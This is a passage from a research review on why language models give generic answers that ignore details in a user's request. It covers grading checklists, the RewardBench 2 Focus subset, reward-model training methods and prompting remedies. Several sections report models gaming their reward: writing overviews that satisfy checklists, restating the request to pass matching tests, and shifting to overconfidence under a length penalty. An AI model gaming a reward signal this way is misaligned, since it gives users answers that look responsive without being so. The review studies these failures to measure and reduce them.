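Evidence that checklists help judges assess individual answers is mixed. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) cites five earlier studies to support its claim that checklists make judges more reliable and bring them closer to human opinion. Furuhashi and colleagues tested this with eight judges and six ways of writing checklists. On pairs of answers, including LLMBar's near misses, six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist. The researchers also tried using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed, which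 significantly improved results in 20 of 48 comparisons. There was no significant improvement when judges scored one answer at a time.

The human scores may be part of the problem in that last test, since experts rating the same answers agreed only modestly (0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones). Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for checklist questions whose removal brought a judge's scores closer to the human scores. These made up about 40% of the questions in checklists that had made agreement worse. But people who read a sample of them found more than 85% usable, and most of those overlapped with questions that people had written.

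### How checklists go wrong

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), experts criticised real rubrics (sets of grading criteria, such as checklists) and sorted the faults into nine types. The first four rows below follow definitions in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks that uses the same scheme. The last row follows a category in *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The router examples are invented.

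| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the request calls for | No question about a second restart |
| Non-atomic | Joins separate demands | "Does the answer avoid a restart and use the laptop as a clue?" |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers nearly the same score | "Is the answer about connection problems?" |
| Hackable | Rewards something a poor answer can easily add | "Does the answer mention the laptop?" |
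| Rigid | Insists on one of several good solutions | "Does the answer recommend the 2.4 GHz band?" |

Yue and colleagues had a judge model, Qwen3-8B, write its own criteria for each request in RewardBench 2. Its accuracy fell from 57.0% without the criteria to 50.6% with them. In a sample of the errors, another model attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to misaligned or rigid ones. A stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did about as well with its own criteria (68.7%) as without them (68.3%).

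Vague wording is another common fault. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that model-written criteria are typically generic, and *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a case in which an underspecified criterion lets an incorrect answer pass. Some generated questions make no sense. In *ExpertLongBench* (2025), GPT-4o's checklist for a legal summary included whether a legal expert or peer had reviewed the summary. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult pairs.

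Missing criteria are the most serious fault in these checklists. If a model fails to account for the working laptop in its answer, it may also leave it out of the checklist, and the router list would then get full marks.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) partly remedies this by writing the criteria after comparing the two answers. Its judge scored 90.7% on RewardBench 2 this way, and 86.2% with criteria written from the request alone. But if both answers are lists about routers, comparing them won't produce a criterion about the laptop.

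A test also needs to handle answers that meet a demand only in part. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) checked whether scientific papers reported certain details for every statistical model they tested. When a paper gave the details for only some of the statistical models, language models often answered "yes" where human raters answered "no". The researchers split several such questions in two, one for partial and one for complete reporting. An answer that uses the laptop but repeats the restart calls for the same split between partial and complete.

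### The Focus subset of RewardBench 2

The fourth test examines the grader. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a six-part benchmark for reward models and judges. One part, Focus, covers unresponsive answers. It has 495 items, each with a user's request and four answers. To make the three bad answers, the researchers had a language model rewrite the request slightly and had other models answer the rewritten versions. The grader has to score the answer to the original request above the other three, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

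One request is for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers cover the bombings' effect on international relations, their environmental impact, and changes in American public opinion. Like the wrong answers in LLMBar, these are close to the topic but don't answer the request.

The next table combines results from Malik and colleagues with later results. The DeepSeek scores come from Yue and colleagues, who held back some items to develop their method. The Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B scores come from *Open Rubric System*, and the last row comes from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

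| Grader | Focus score |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a written guide to judging | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-235B with criteria written for each pair | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with criteria written for each pair | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary small reward model | 16.4% |

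The best reward model gets only about eight items wrong on Focus, so Focus can no longer separate the top models. The full benchmark still can, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists it as not saturated. General language models acting as judges do worse on Focus than good reward models that are much smaller. A high overall score doesn't guarantee a high Focus score. Qwen3-235B with criteria for each pair beats the Skywork model on the full benchmark, 90.7% to 84.1%, but trails it by nearly 12 points on Focus.

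Training data can make a large difference to scores on Focus. Malik and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on two collections of preferences, and the best version scored 71.3% with one collection and 93.7% with the other. The smallest model's 16.4% on 495 items is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be chance, so something about the wrong answers must have led it to choose them.

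Generated criteria also look better on Focus than in the overall scores. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on Focus without criteria and about 77% with criteria from any of three other models. Its average over the whole benchmark didn't improve, largely because its safety score fell from 69.6% to between 41% and 53%.

A grader can do well on Focus and still rate the router list highly. The wrong answers in Focus are about visibly different questions, so a grader can reject them by comparing subjects. None is a generic answer to the right question, and none is wrong only because it misses a fact the user mentioned in passing. Malik and colleagues manually checked their method of producing wrong answers, but not every item, so some "wrong" answers may be acceptable. The top scores suggest that there are few of these.

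### What 12 failures in 300 can tell

Suppose a tester sends an assistant 300 requests and finds 12 context-ignoring responses. The failure rate is 4%, but another 300 requests of the same kind would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and it works well for rare events. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, its limits are

[ *p* + z²/2*n* ± z√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + z²/*n*)

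where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 300, the middle of the interval is 0.0458 and the distance to each limit is 0.0228, so the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. The highest plausible rate is three times the lowest.

| Failures | Requests | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 12 | 300 | 4.0% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| 20 | 300 | 6.7% | 4.4% to 10.1% |
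| 48 | 1,200 | 4.0% | 3.0% to 5.3% |

If one assistant fails 12 times and another 20 times, the tester can't yet say which is better. Using four times as many requests roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. Requests that share a template add less information, because an assistant that fails on one will probably fail on the others.

The interval doesn't include grader error, which can be just as large. If the grader catches 80% of context-ignoring responses but also flags 2% of good answers, an observed rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. Nearly half of the 12 flagged answers would be false alarms, so people should read all of them.

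### What human graders need

Graders need to see the whole request, including earlier turns, because they can judge whether an answer is responsive only by comparing it with what the user asked. A grader who sees only the last message may not know that the user mentioned a restart three messages earlier.

A test should also record responsiveness separately from quality. If a grader gives the router list 7 out of 10, nobody can tell whether it lost points for the repeated restart or for dull prose. Two entries, such as "quality 8, responsive: no", keep the failure visible. *PIVOT* (2026), a study of AI tutors, does this with language models as judges. One judge grades only fluency, and another grades relevance, with instructions to reject a reply that is generic in a way that ignores the tutoring context. Both see the full conversation.

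Asking graders to rate "relevance" is not enough, because the word has several meanings. An empty answer or "I don't know" counts as trivially relevant under the grading instructions in *WinSyn* (2026). The human graders in the study by Shomee and colleagues read their instructions differently. Some gave credit for details about a hazard only if the question was about that hazard, while others accepted details about any hazard. A clearer test would have the grader list the facts in the request that should affect the answer, then mark whether the answer took account of each.

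When graders compare two answers, they need a way to reject both. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives its relevance judge separate labels for a tie between two good answers and a tie between two bad ones. Without a "both bad" label, a comparison of two unresponsive answers would produce either a winner or a tie that doesn't show whether the answers were good or bad. The judge must also explain how each answer addresses or misses the prompt before scoring them.

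### A practical combination

Paired requests are the best basis for a test because they show directly whether a detail affects the advice. A tester could collect about 300 requests, each with one decisive detail, then write one version that changes the detail and another that only rewords the request. Two people who know the subject should agree on how the answer ought to change. They can also write two or three checklist questions about the decisive facts, which is less work than writing a full checklist and avoids padding it with questions about style.

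A judge can then answer those questions for all 900 answers. The tester can choose that judge partly by its Focus score, since a judge that often picks a near miss is unlikely to detect a neglected fact. People should read every answer the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. Matching takes little compute, so the tester can also run it on a larger set of ordinary conversations, after removing any restatement of the request from the answers, to find answers that need checking.

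No published study has tested this combination as a whole. It would be a poor measure of how often an assistant ignores ordinary requests, because every request in the paired set contains a detail that somebody chose for its importance. It would also miss details that the test's writers didn't think to change and most failures that build up over a long conversation. An answer can also use every fact in the message and still fail to get the printer online, and only the user can report that.

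## Which changes to training make models attend to the request?

Training on checklists written for each request has the best evidence so far. Most other methods change how the reward model learns, which makes it better at rejecting answers to other questions. Few studies have tested whether these methods also make it prefer the short printer answer to the router list.

### Adding answers from other prompts

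Reward models can learn to ignore the prompt partly because both answers in a training pair are usually on topic. Liu and colleagues address this with a method called RRM (robust reward model), which adds pairs with off-topic answers.

RRM is based on a causal diagram in which the prompt and the two answers together determine how well each answer meets the request, while the answers alone determine features such as length and bold type. A rater's choice may depend only on how well the answers meet the request, or on those features too. Ordinary training data doesn't always show which is true, so RRM adds pairs in which those features no longer predict the winning answer.

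The researchers shuffle the dataset twice and give each prompt the answers from two other examples. Each prompt then has six answers, two of its own and four borrowed, which form 15 possible pairs. Three rules label them:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the rater's choice stands.
- If only one belongs to it, that answer wins, even if the rater had rejected it in the original pair.
- If neither does, the result is a tie.

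Each original pair therefore yields eight new pairs with a winner and six ties. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the original pairs. In the eight new pairs with a winner, it wins half the time on average, because the winners and losers come from the same mix of answers. A model that always picked the longer answer would then be right on (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 53%, of the nine pairs with a winner.

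Many of the new pairs are so easy that a reward model learns little from them. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept the pairs where the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They then trained on 2.4 million pairs, including the original 700,000.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was in Chat Hard, from 51.5% to 65.6%. This category is the most relevant here because most of it comes from LLMBar, the set of answer pairs that includes near misses. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code depend less on superficial features.

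They also added a useless phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to new answers and let each reward model pick the best. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

But a reward model could fit all the added pairs and still give the higher score to the router list. This would happen if it gave every off-topic answer the same low score and ranked the on-topic ones by how polished they were.

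Taking answers from similar prompts, as in Shen and colleagues' contrasting pairs, would make the test harder. But it would also make the labelling rule less reliable, because an answer to one printer question may be a good answer to another.

### Training first on the pairs that need the prompt

Mao and colleagues change the order of training instead of adding data. They use the prompt-free gap described earlier, which they measure as the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one.

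For each pair in a batch, a program estimates this gap by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It then separates the pairs with small gaps from those with large ones, using a threshold that it updates during training. The reward model learns from the pairs with small or negative gaps, and the others go back into the pool, each a limited number of times.

Suppose the reward model scores the router list 2 points above the short printer answer under every prompt. If a rater chose the printer answer, the gap (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) is −2, so that pair goes first. If a rater chose the list in reply to a vague message, the gap is +2, so that pair comes later.

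Training on the first pair can help either by teaching the reward model to use the prompt or by reducing its general bias towards lists. In the second pair, the reward model already ranks the right response higher for a reason unrelated to the prompt, so training on that pair may only strengthen the bias.

The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench for both of the artificial datasets described earlier. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.8% with the dataset that favoured longer answers, and from 46.4% to 51.6% with the one that had contradictory pairs. The second gain almost undid the harm those pairs had caused.

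On ordinary preference data, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B reached 82%, compared with 77% for RRM and 72% for standard training. Its Chat Hard score rose from 50% to 59%. With a Mistral model, the corresponding overall scores were 75%, 70% and 66%.

A careless label can look much like a useful exception. If a rater picks the worse answer by mistake, the gap for that pair will often be negative, and the method will train on that pair early. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that a score may not be a simple sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, so they use the split to choose training pairs and don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

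### Guessing the prompt from the answer

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CARP, a training signal based on testing whether a request can be guessed from its answer.

They first collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, one from an existing dataset and three from different language models. A language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Another network reduces each answer to its 192 strongest features. A simple decoder then learns to predict the prompt's embedding from those features. Since the four answers share a prompt but differ in style, the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common.

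The decoder's squared error measures how badly the answer reveals the prompt. If e is this error and r is the reward model's score, the loss for a training pair is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · [e(chosen) − e(rejected)] )

where k sets the strength of the new term. When the chosen answer reveals the prompt better than the rejected one, the term is negative, so the reward model needs a larger lead to get the same loss. Suppose the two scores are equal. Ordinary training would push them apart with a strength of 0.50. If the new term is −1, the strength rises to 0.73, and if it is +1, it falls to 0.27. Human labels therefore count for more when they agree with the decoder.

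To test the decoder, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 good answers to be longer or more flattering without changing the facts. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. When the training data had only one answer per prompt, this fell to 79.3%, and using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%. Training on several answers to the same prompt therefore worked better than training on the same number of answers to different prompts.

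The decoder was no better than chance at predicting which of two answers people preferred (48.7%). Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds information the human labels lack, but it could also mean that the decoder is too coarse to help. People presumably prefer the more responsive answer more often than not, so a good measure of responsiveness should predict their preferences at least slightly better than chance.

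If a user asks how to break into a house, a safe refusal may contain little about houses or locks, while a harmful answer makes the request easy to infer. The new term would then weaken the model's training to prefer the refusal. Lu and colleagues switch the term off when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set threshold, which affected about 7% of the training pairs. Accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

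CARP raised the overall RewardBench accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter reward model from 83.22% to 86.83%, and its Chat Hard score from 63.4% to 68.9%. RRM, which the researchers adapted to a reward model that can't record ties, scored 85.93% overall. With a two-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.5% and CARP 74.5%.

The most relevant test compared a long, on-topic answer with an equally polite one that drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic answer 50.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The CARP model preferred it 64.2% of the time, so it was still wrong in more than a third of cases. An answer could also lower the decoder's error by restating the user's message before giving the router list, just as it could wrongly pass a matching test that way.

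### Rewarding attention to the prompt

Dou and colleagues found that the reward model gave little attention to the text of the prompt, and they designed a training method, AttnRM, to increase it. The method divides each prompt into segments of equal length and asks a language model which ones matter for judging the answer. Training then adds two terms to the usual loss. The first encourages the reward model to give those segments more attention when it produces its score. The second penalises very uneven attention, because otherwise the reward model could satisfy the first term by concentrating on a few words.

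Average accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar comparisons rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%. Choosing the right segments of the prompt seems to matter. Excluding ties, language models trained with AttnRM won 63.8% of comparisons against models trained with the ordinary reward model when GPT-4o chose the segments, and 57.5% when AttnRM raised attention to the whole prompt instead.

The method therefore depends on another model to identify the important details. In the printer example, GPT-4o would have to identify the working laptop as important. If it did, the reward model would give that sentence more attention but might still interpret it wrongly. The experiments also used only one base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

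### Marking examples that depend on the user's text

Wang and colleagues change instruction fine-tuning instead, by marking the few training examples that depend on text from the user.

A program runs each conversation through a small fine-tuned model. For every word of an answer, it adds up the attention that each of the model's attention heads (the parts that distribute attention) gives to the user's messages, and keeps the highest total. If these totals average more than 0.6 over the answer, the program adds a special marker to the user's instruction. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a popular dataset, passed this threshold. The new model trains on the marked data, and the same marker in a later prompt then signals that the answer should draw on the supplied text.

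The researchers tested three models with three training datasets. In all nine combinations, the marker raised the average score on four tests of finding or using information in a passage. The largest gain was in retrieving a hidden sentence, where the score of Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT rose from 34% to 70%. Most other gains were a few points or less.

On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation in which GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, scores rose in six combinations and fell in three. The combination with the largest retrieval gain fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the marked examples may teach a style as well as how to use context.

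Somebody also has to decide when to add the marker. A company could add it to every message on a printer support site, but there is no rule that simple for a general assistant. All the tests also use questions about facts in a passage, not requests for advice that depends on somebody's situation.

### Training on checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) replaces the reward model's single score with answers to specific questions. Its method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, began with 130,000 requests from real users and worked as follows:

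1. Four models of different sizes answered each request, so that the answers varied in quality.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, listed the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
3. The model in training wrote two answers to each request.
4. The larger model scored both answers on every question 25 times, and the method averaged the scores. Where a program could check the demand exactly, its result counted for half.
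5. The weighted average gave each answer a total. The 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question became training data, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

Suppose the checklist for the router user has three questions: does the answer avoid another restart (weight 100), does it use the working laptop as a clue (100), and is it well organised (50)? The router list scores 10, 20 and 95, a weighted average of 31. The short printer answer scores 95, 90 and 70, a weighted average of 88. If the checklist had only the organisation question, the router list would score higher, 95 to 70.

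Checklists seem to work better when the larger model sees sample answers before writing them. On FollowBench, a test of requests with several conditions, the starting model met every condition in 71.4% of cases. Training raised this to 72.8% when the larger model wrote the checklist questions from the request alone, and to 75.3% when it based them on sample answers. On another test, InFoBench, the two kinds of checklist worked equally well.

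For comparison, the same 72-billion-parameter model also graded answers without a checklist, again averaging 25 scores. Training on those grades lowered the trained model's InFoBench score from 78.1% to 76.1%, while training on checklist grades raised it to 84.1%. So the gain didn't come simply from using a larger model as the grader.

In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. When the judge gave an overall grade without a checklist, it scored both a correct translation and a string of nonsense in several scripts at 100. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the nonsense 0.

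The method's best results on FollowBench were for conditions on content, such as a requirement to consider inflation when answering a question about interest rates. It raised the share of requests of this kind for which the model met every condition from 60.0% to 66.4%. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered that share to 52.8%. The paper suggests that checklists encourage models to attend to the full instruction, while other kinds of feedback may reward attention to only part of it.

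In early experiments with checklists, models sometimes learned to write a general overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Such overviews are close to the generic answers the method should prevent, so a checklist for each request is not enough by itself. The researchers then added an item to every checklist, and gave it the highest weight, to check whether the response addressed the request directly and without unnecessary information.

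The earlier model that answered "China" to satisfy a word-count rule showed that programs can't replace the judge. In the FollowBench results for content, the score stayed at 59.2% with programs alone, fell to 55.2% with the judge alone, and improved only when the two were combined. Scoring all the answers took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, but using five scores per question instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit. The trained model had seven billion parameters and the grader was much larger, so the study doesn't show whether a leading model could improve by grading itself.

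### Better scores or better answers?

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better assistant. The checklist method scored below Skywork on RewardBench (80.7% against 89.9% on Chat Hard, and 71.4% against 93.0% on safety), but training with it produced a model that followed instructions better. In a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest trained model.

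Three of the studies tested their reward models on AlpacaEval 2.0. In some tests the reward model only picked the best of several answers, so the language model didn't change. In others it picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the language model was trained on those pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Ordinary reward model | Changed reward model |
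|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Picks the best of 64 answers | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels pairs for training | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Mao and colleagues | Picks the best of 32 answers | 35.8% | 44.7% |
| Mao and colleagues | Labels pairs for training | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | Picks the best of 8 answers | 48.3% | 49.9% |

Liu et al. and Mao et al. therefore show that a trained model gives better answers. Lu et al. don't show this, and even their gain from picking answers is small.

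Much of the improvement from RRM may come from shorter answers. After training, the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the win rate without the length correction rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. A method called ODIN, which removes only the effect of length from the reward, reached 48.3% with the correction. On MT-Bench, ODIN scored 8.39, RRM 8.31 and the ordinary reward model 7.27. Shorter answers may well be better, but they aren't necessarily more responsive to the request.

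The attention method also improved the trained model's answers. On requests for help, they won 38% of comparisons with answers from a model trained on the ordinary reward model, and lost 22%. On summaries, which depend heavily on the supplied text, they won 62% and lost 29%. Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models directly and found that they used passages better but had mixed results in conversation.

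The checklist study comes closest to measuring responsiveness, because InFoBench and FollowBench check whether an answer meets the particular demands of a request, though only those the request states. None of the six studies reports a more direct test, which would change one decisive fact in a request and check whether the trained model's advice changes with it.

### When one bias replaces another

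Another approach removes specific biases. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a small network to guess a feature of each pair of answers, such as which is longer, from the reward model's internal state. They then penalise the reward model according to how much its state reveals that feature. The method can handle length, flattery and formatting, but someone has to choose the feature first, and it would miss a vague answer of ordinary length and format.

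Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which is that suppressing one bias can lead a model to exploit another that tends to occur with it. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the answer. They used three penalty levels, including zero, with four training runs at each.

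| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the length penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in factual accuracy. The extra confidence may have caused the errors, but the penalty could also have harmed accuracy in other ways.

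Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testers can't, in general, use scores on a fixed set of answers to tell whether a correction succeeded or moved the bias elsewhere, even if they know the true quality of every answer. This is because the effect of a reward also depends on the model that developers train with it.

Suppose a corrected reward model gives confident-sounding answers 1 extra point, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is β = 0.5. By the earlier formula, training multiplies the odds of such answers by 7.39. If they make up 1% of the starting model's answers, their share rises to 7%. If they make up 30%, it rises to 76%. The reward model would get the same RewardBench score in both cases.

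The objection applies most directly to methods that target one named feature. RRM and Mao and colleagues' method are designed to reduce every preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, so they leave fewer obvious substitutes. But a model could still learn to restate the user's details and then give standard advice. CARP's decoder might encourage this. The overviews in the checklist experiments were a similar substitution.

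Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a substitution. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two different starting models, either by picking the best of several answers or by a short training run. Researchers should then report changes in length, confidence and flattery along with the quality of the answers. A matching test with any restatement removed would make sense for methods meant to make models attend to the request.

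## What helps without retraining the model?

Developers and users who can't retrain a model can still change what goes into it, how it picks its words, and which of its answers the user sees. Asking clarifying questions and repeating the request have the best evidence, followed by choosing among several answers. The evidence for writing an answer in two passes comes from smaller experiments. Context-aware decoding ranks last because it made answers worse in its newest test. None of these studies tested whether advice takes account of a fact the user mentioned in passing, so applying their results to the router user is partly guesswork.

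### Asking before answering

A clarifying question helps when the request leaves something out. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang and Xu (2026) made 518 real search queries vaguer, for instance by leaving out the date or place. Every model tested got better results when it could ask one question before searching, and a second and third question improved them further.

In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents that turned users' requests into database queries also did better when they asked more questions. Accuracy rose from 64.9% when the agent had to ask two questions to 88.9% when it had to ask ten, but some questions were unimportant or impossible for the user to answer. In coding tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often levelled off or got worse with more questions. A model trained to ask only useful, answerable questions did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions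 per task instead of 5.1.

A model that asks a clarifying question still has to use the reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions about financial tables. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards they asked for it roughly 70% of the time, but when they did, only 28% of one model's final answers and 18% of the other's were right. Part of the problem was that the models asked about the wrong thing, and the simulated user gave a useful reply only if they asked about the missing detail.

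The router user has already said which devices still connect, so the model doesn't need to ask that, as it might after a vague message. A better question is whether the printer has ever joined this network. If it has, it can presumably use the router's frequency band.

The annoyance seems to be small, but there is a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the assistant's recommendations, and two of every three broke a requirement the user had stated.

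| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that answering was extra effort. But they checked less, and the flaws they accepted were facts the assistant had neglected. In one scenario, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves and respected the answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a flaw in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. The participants did not have to live with their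 choices, so they may have checked less than they would at home. Still, if an assistant asks the router user a sensible question and then suggests another restart, the user may be less likely to object.

### Repeating the request

A language model processes text from left to right, so it reads the start of a message without access to the end. If the message appears twice, the model can use all of it when processing each word of the second copy.

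Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With reasoning off, repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly lowered it. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone.

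Fourteen of the 70 combinations used tasks that the researchers had designed to show the benefit. On one of these tasks, giving the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Repetition still won at least 33 of the other 56 combinations. It did not make the answers longer, and it added delay only for Claude models with very long prompts.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition won 5 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because a model's reasoning often begins by restating the request. The gain is therefore probably small for current assistants that reason before they answer.

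Repetition also has costs that a user doesn't see. According to Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, it doubles the memory needed to store the processed prompt and quadruples the attention computation while the model reads it. They tested several versions on Qwen 2.5-3B:

| Added after the prompt | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% |
| A summary of the prompt | 67.9% |
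| The least predictable 15% of the prompt | 68.3% |
| The whole prompt again | 68.5% |

The summary is the closest of these to restating a request in other words, and it took more computation than a full second copy. Full repetition also lowered accuracy on two of the seven tests, from 62.5% to 60.3% on MMLU and from 27.8% to 27.3% on MMLU-Pro. All of these tests use questions with a known answer, so they don't show whether repetition makes advice more specific. Repeating only the least predictable words might suit the router message, because "my laptop connects" is probably harder to predict than "my printer won't connect". A user can easily try full repetition by pasting the message twice.

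### Choosing among several answers

A model that usually gives generic answers may give a responsive one if it tries several times. Suppose each attempt has a 35% chance of being responsive. Eight independent attempts will then include at least one responsive answer 97% of the time. If the chance is only 2%, that falls to 15%.

One way for the developer to then pick the right answer is to prefer answers from which the request can be inferred. Li and colleagues reranked chatbot replies this way in 2015, using mutual information. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, trained a model on text in reverse order and used it to score each answer by how probable the question was given that answer. Choosing answers by this score raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by up to 5% over choosing the answer with the highest probability under the original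 model.

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, describe a simpler method called FLIP. A model reads only the answer and writes the request that most plausibly led to it. A program then compares the two requests word by word:

score = 2 × (number of shared words) / (total words in both requests)

Suppose the user wrote, "I restarted the router and my laptop connects but my printer does not. What next?" From the router list, the model might infer the request "How do I fix a device that will not connect?" The two requests have two words in common, which account for four of their 25 words, so the score is 0.16. From the short printer answer, the model might infer "Why does my laptop connect but my printer does not?" This request has seven words in common with the user's, which account for 14 of their 25 words, so the score is 0.56 and the program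 would choose the short answer.

The researchers tested FLIP with 13 small models on Focus, the part of RewardBench 2 with answers to slightly different requests. On average, FLIP picked the right answer 59.6% of the time. The best ordinary way of using the same models as judges scored 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On factual accuracy, mathematics and precise instructions, FLIP averaged only 23% to 28%, so it seems to detect little beyond whether an answer fits the request.

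The comparison may overstate FLIP's advantage. As an ordinary judge, Qwen3-8B scored at most 48.3% in this study but 74.4% in the one by Yue and colleagues, slightly above its 72.2% with FLIP. Wang and colleagues limited every method to 512 tokens, which may have cut some judges off before they reached a verdict. The best trained reward model gets nearly every Focus item right, so a developer who can run one has less need for FLIP.

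A restatement of the user's message can make an unresponsive answer score well in reranking, just as it can in a matching test, so the developer should remove the restatement before scoring. Writing eight answers takes about eight times as much computation as writing one, although generating them in parallel can limit the delay.

### Answering first and formatting second

Simple restrictions on form, such as a ban on commas, can make models give much less detailed answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model first answered freely, then rewrote its answer to obey the restriction. They used ten prompts and two bans, one on commas and one on the word "the". The table compares the length of the restricted answers with that of unrestricted ones.

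| Model | Length kept in one pass | Length kept in two passes | Share of the lost length recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% | 53% |

So these models could write longer answers under the bans but usually didn't when the ban came with the question. But length is an imperfect measure of recovery, because a rewrite can add words without restoring the lost content. In the same study, one-pass answers without bullet points kept 89% of the original length but only 58% of the factual claims.

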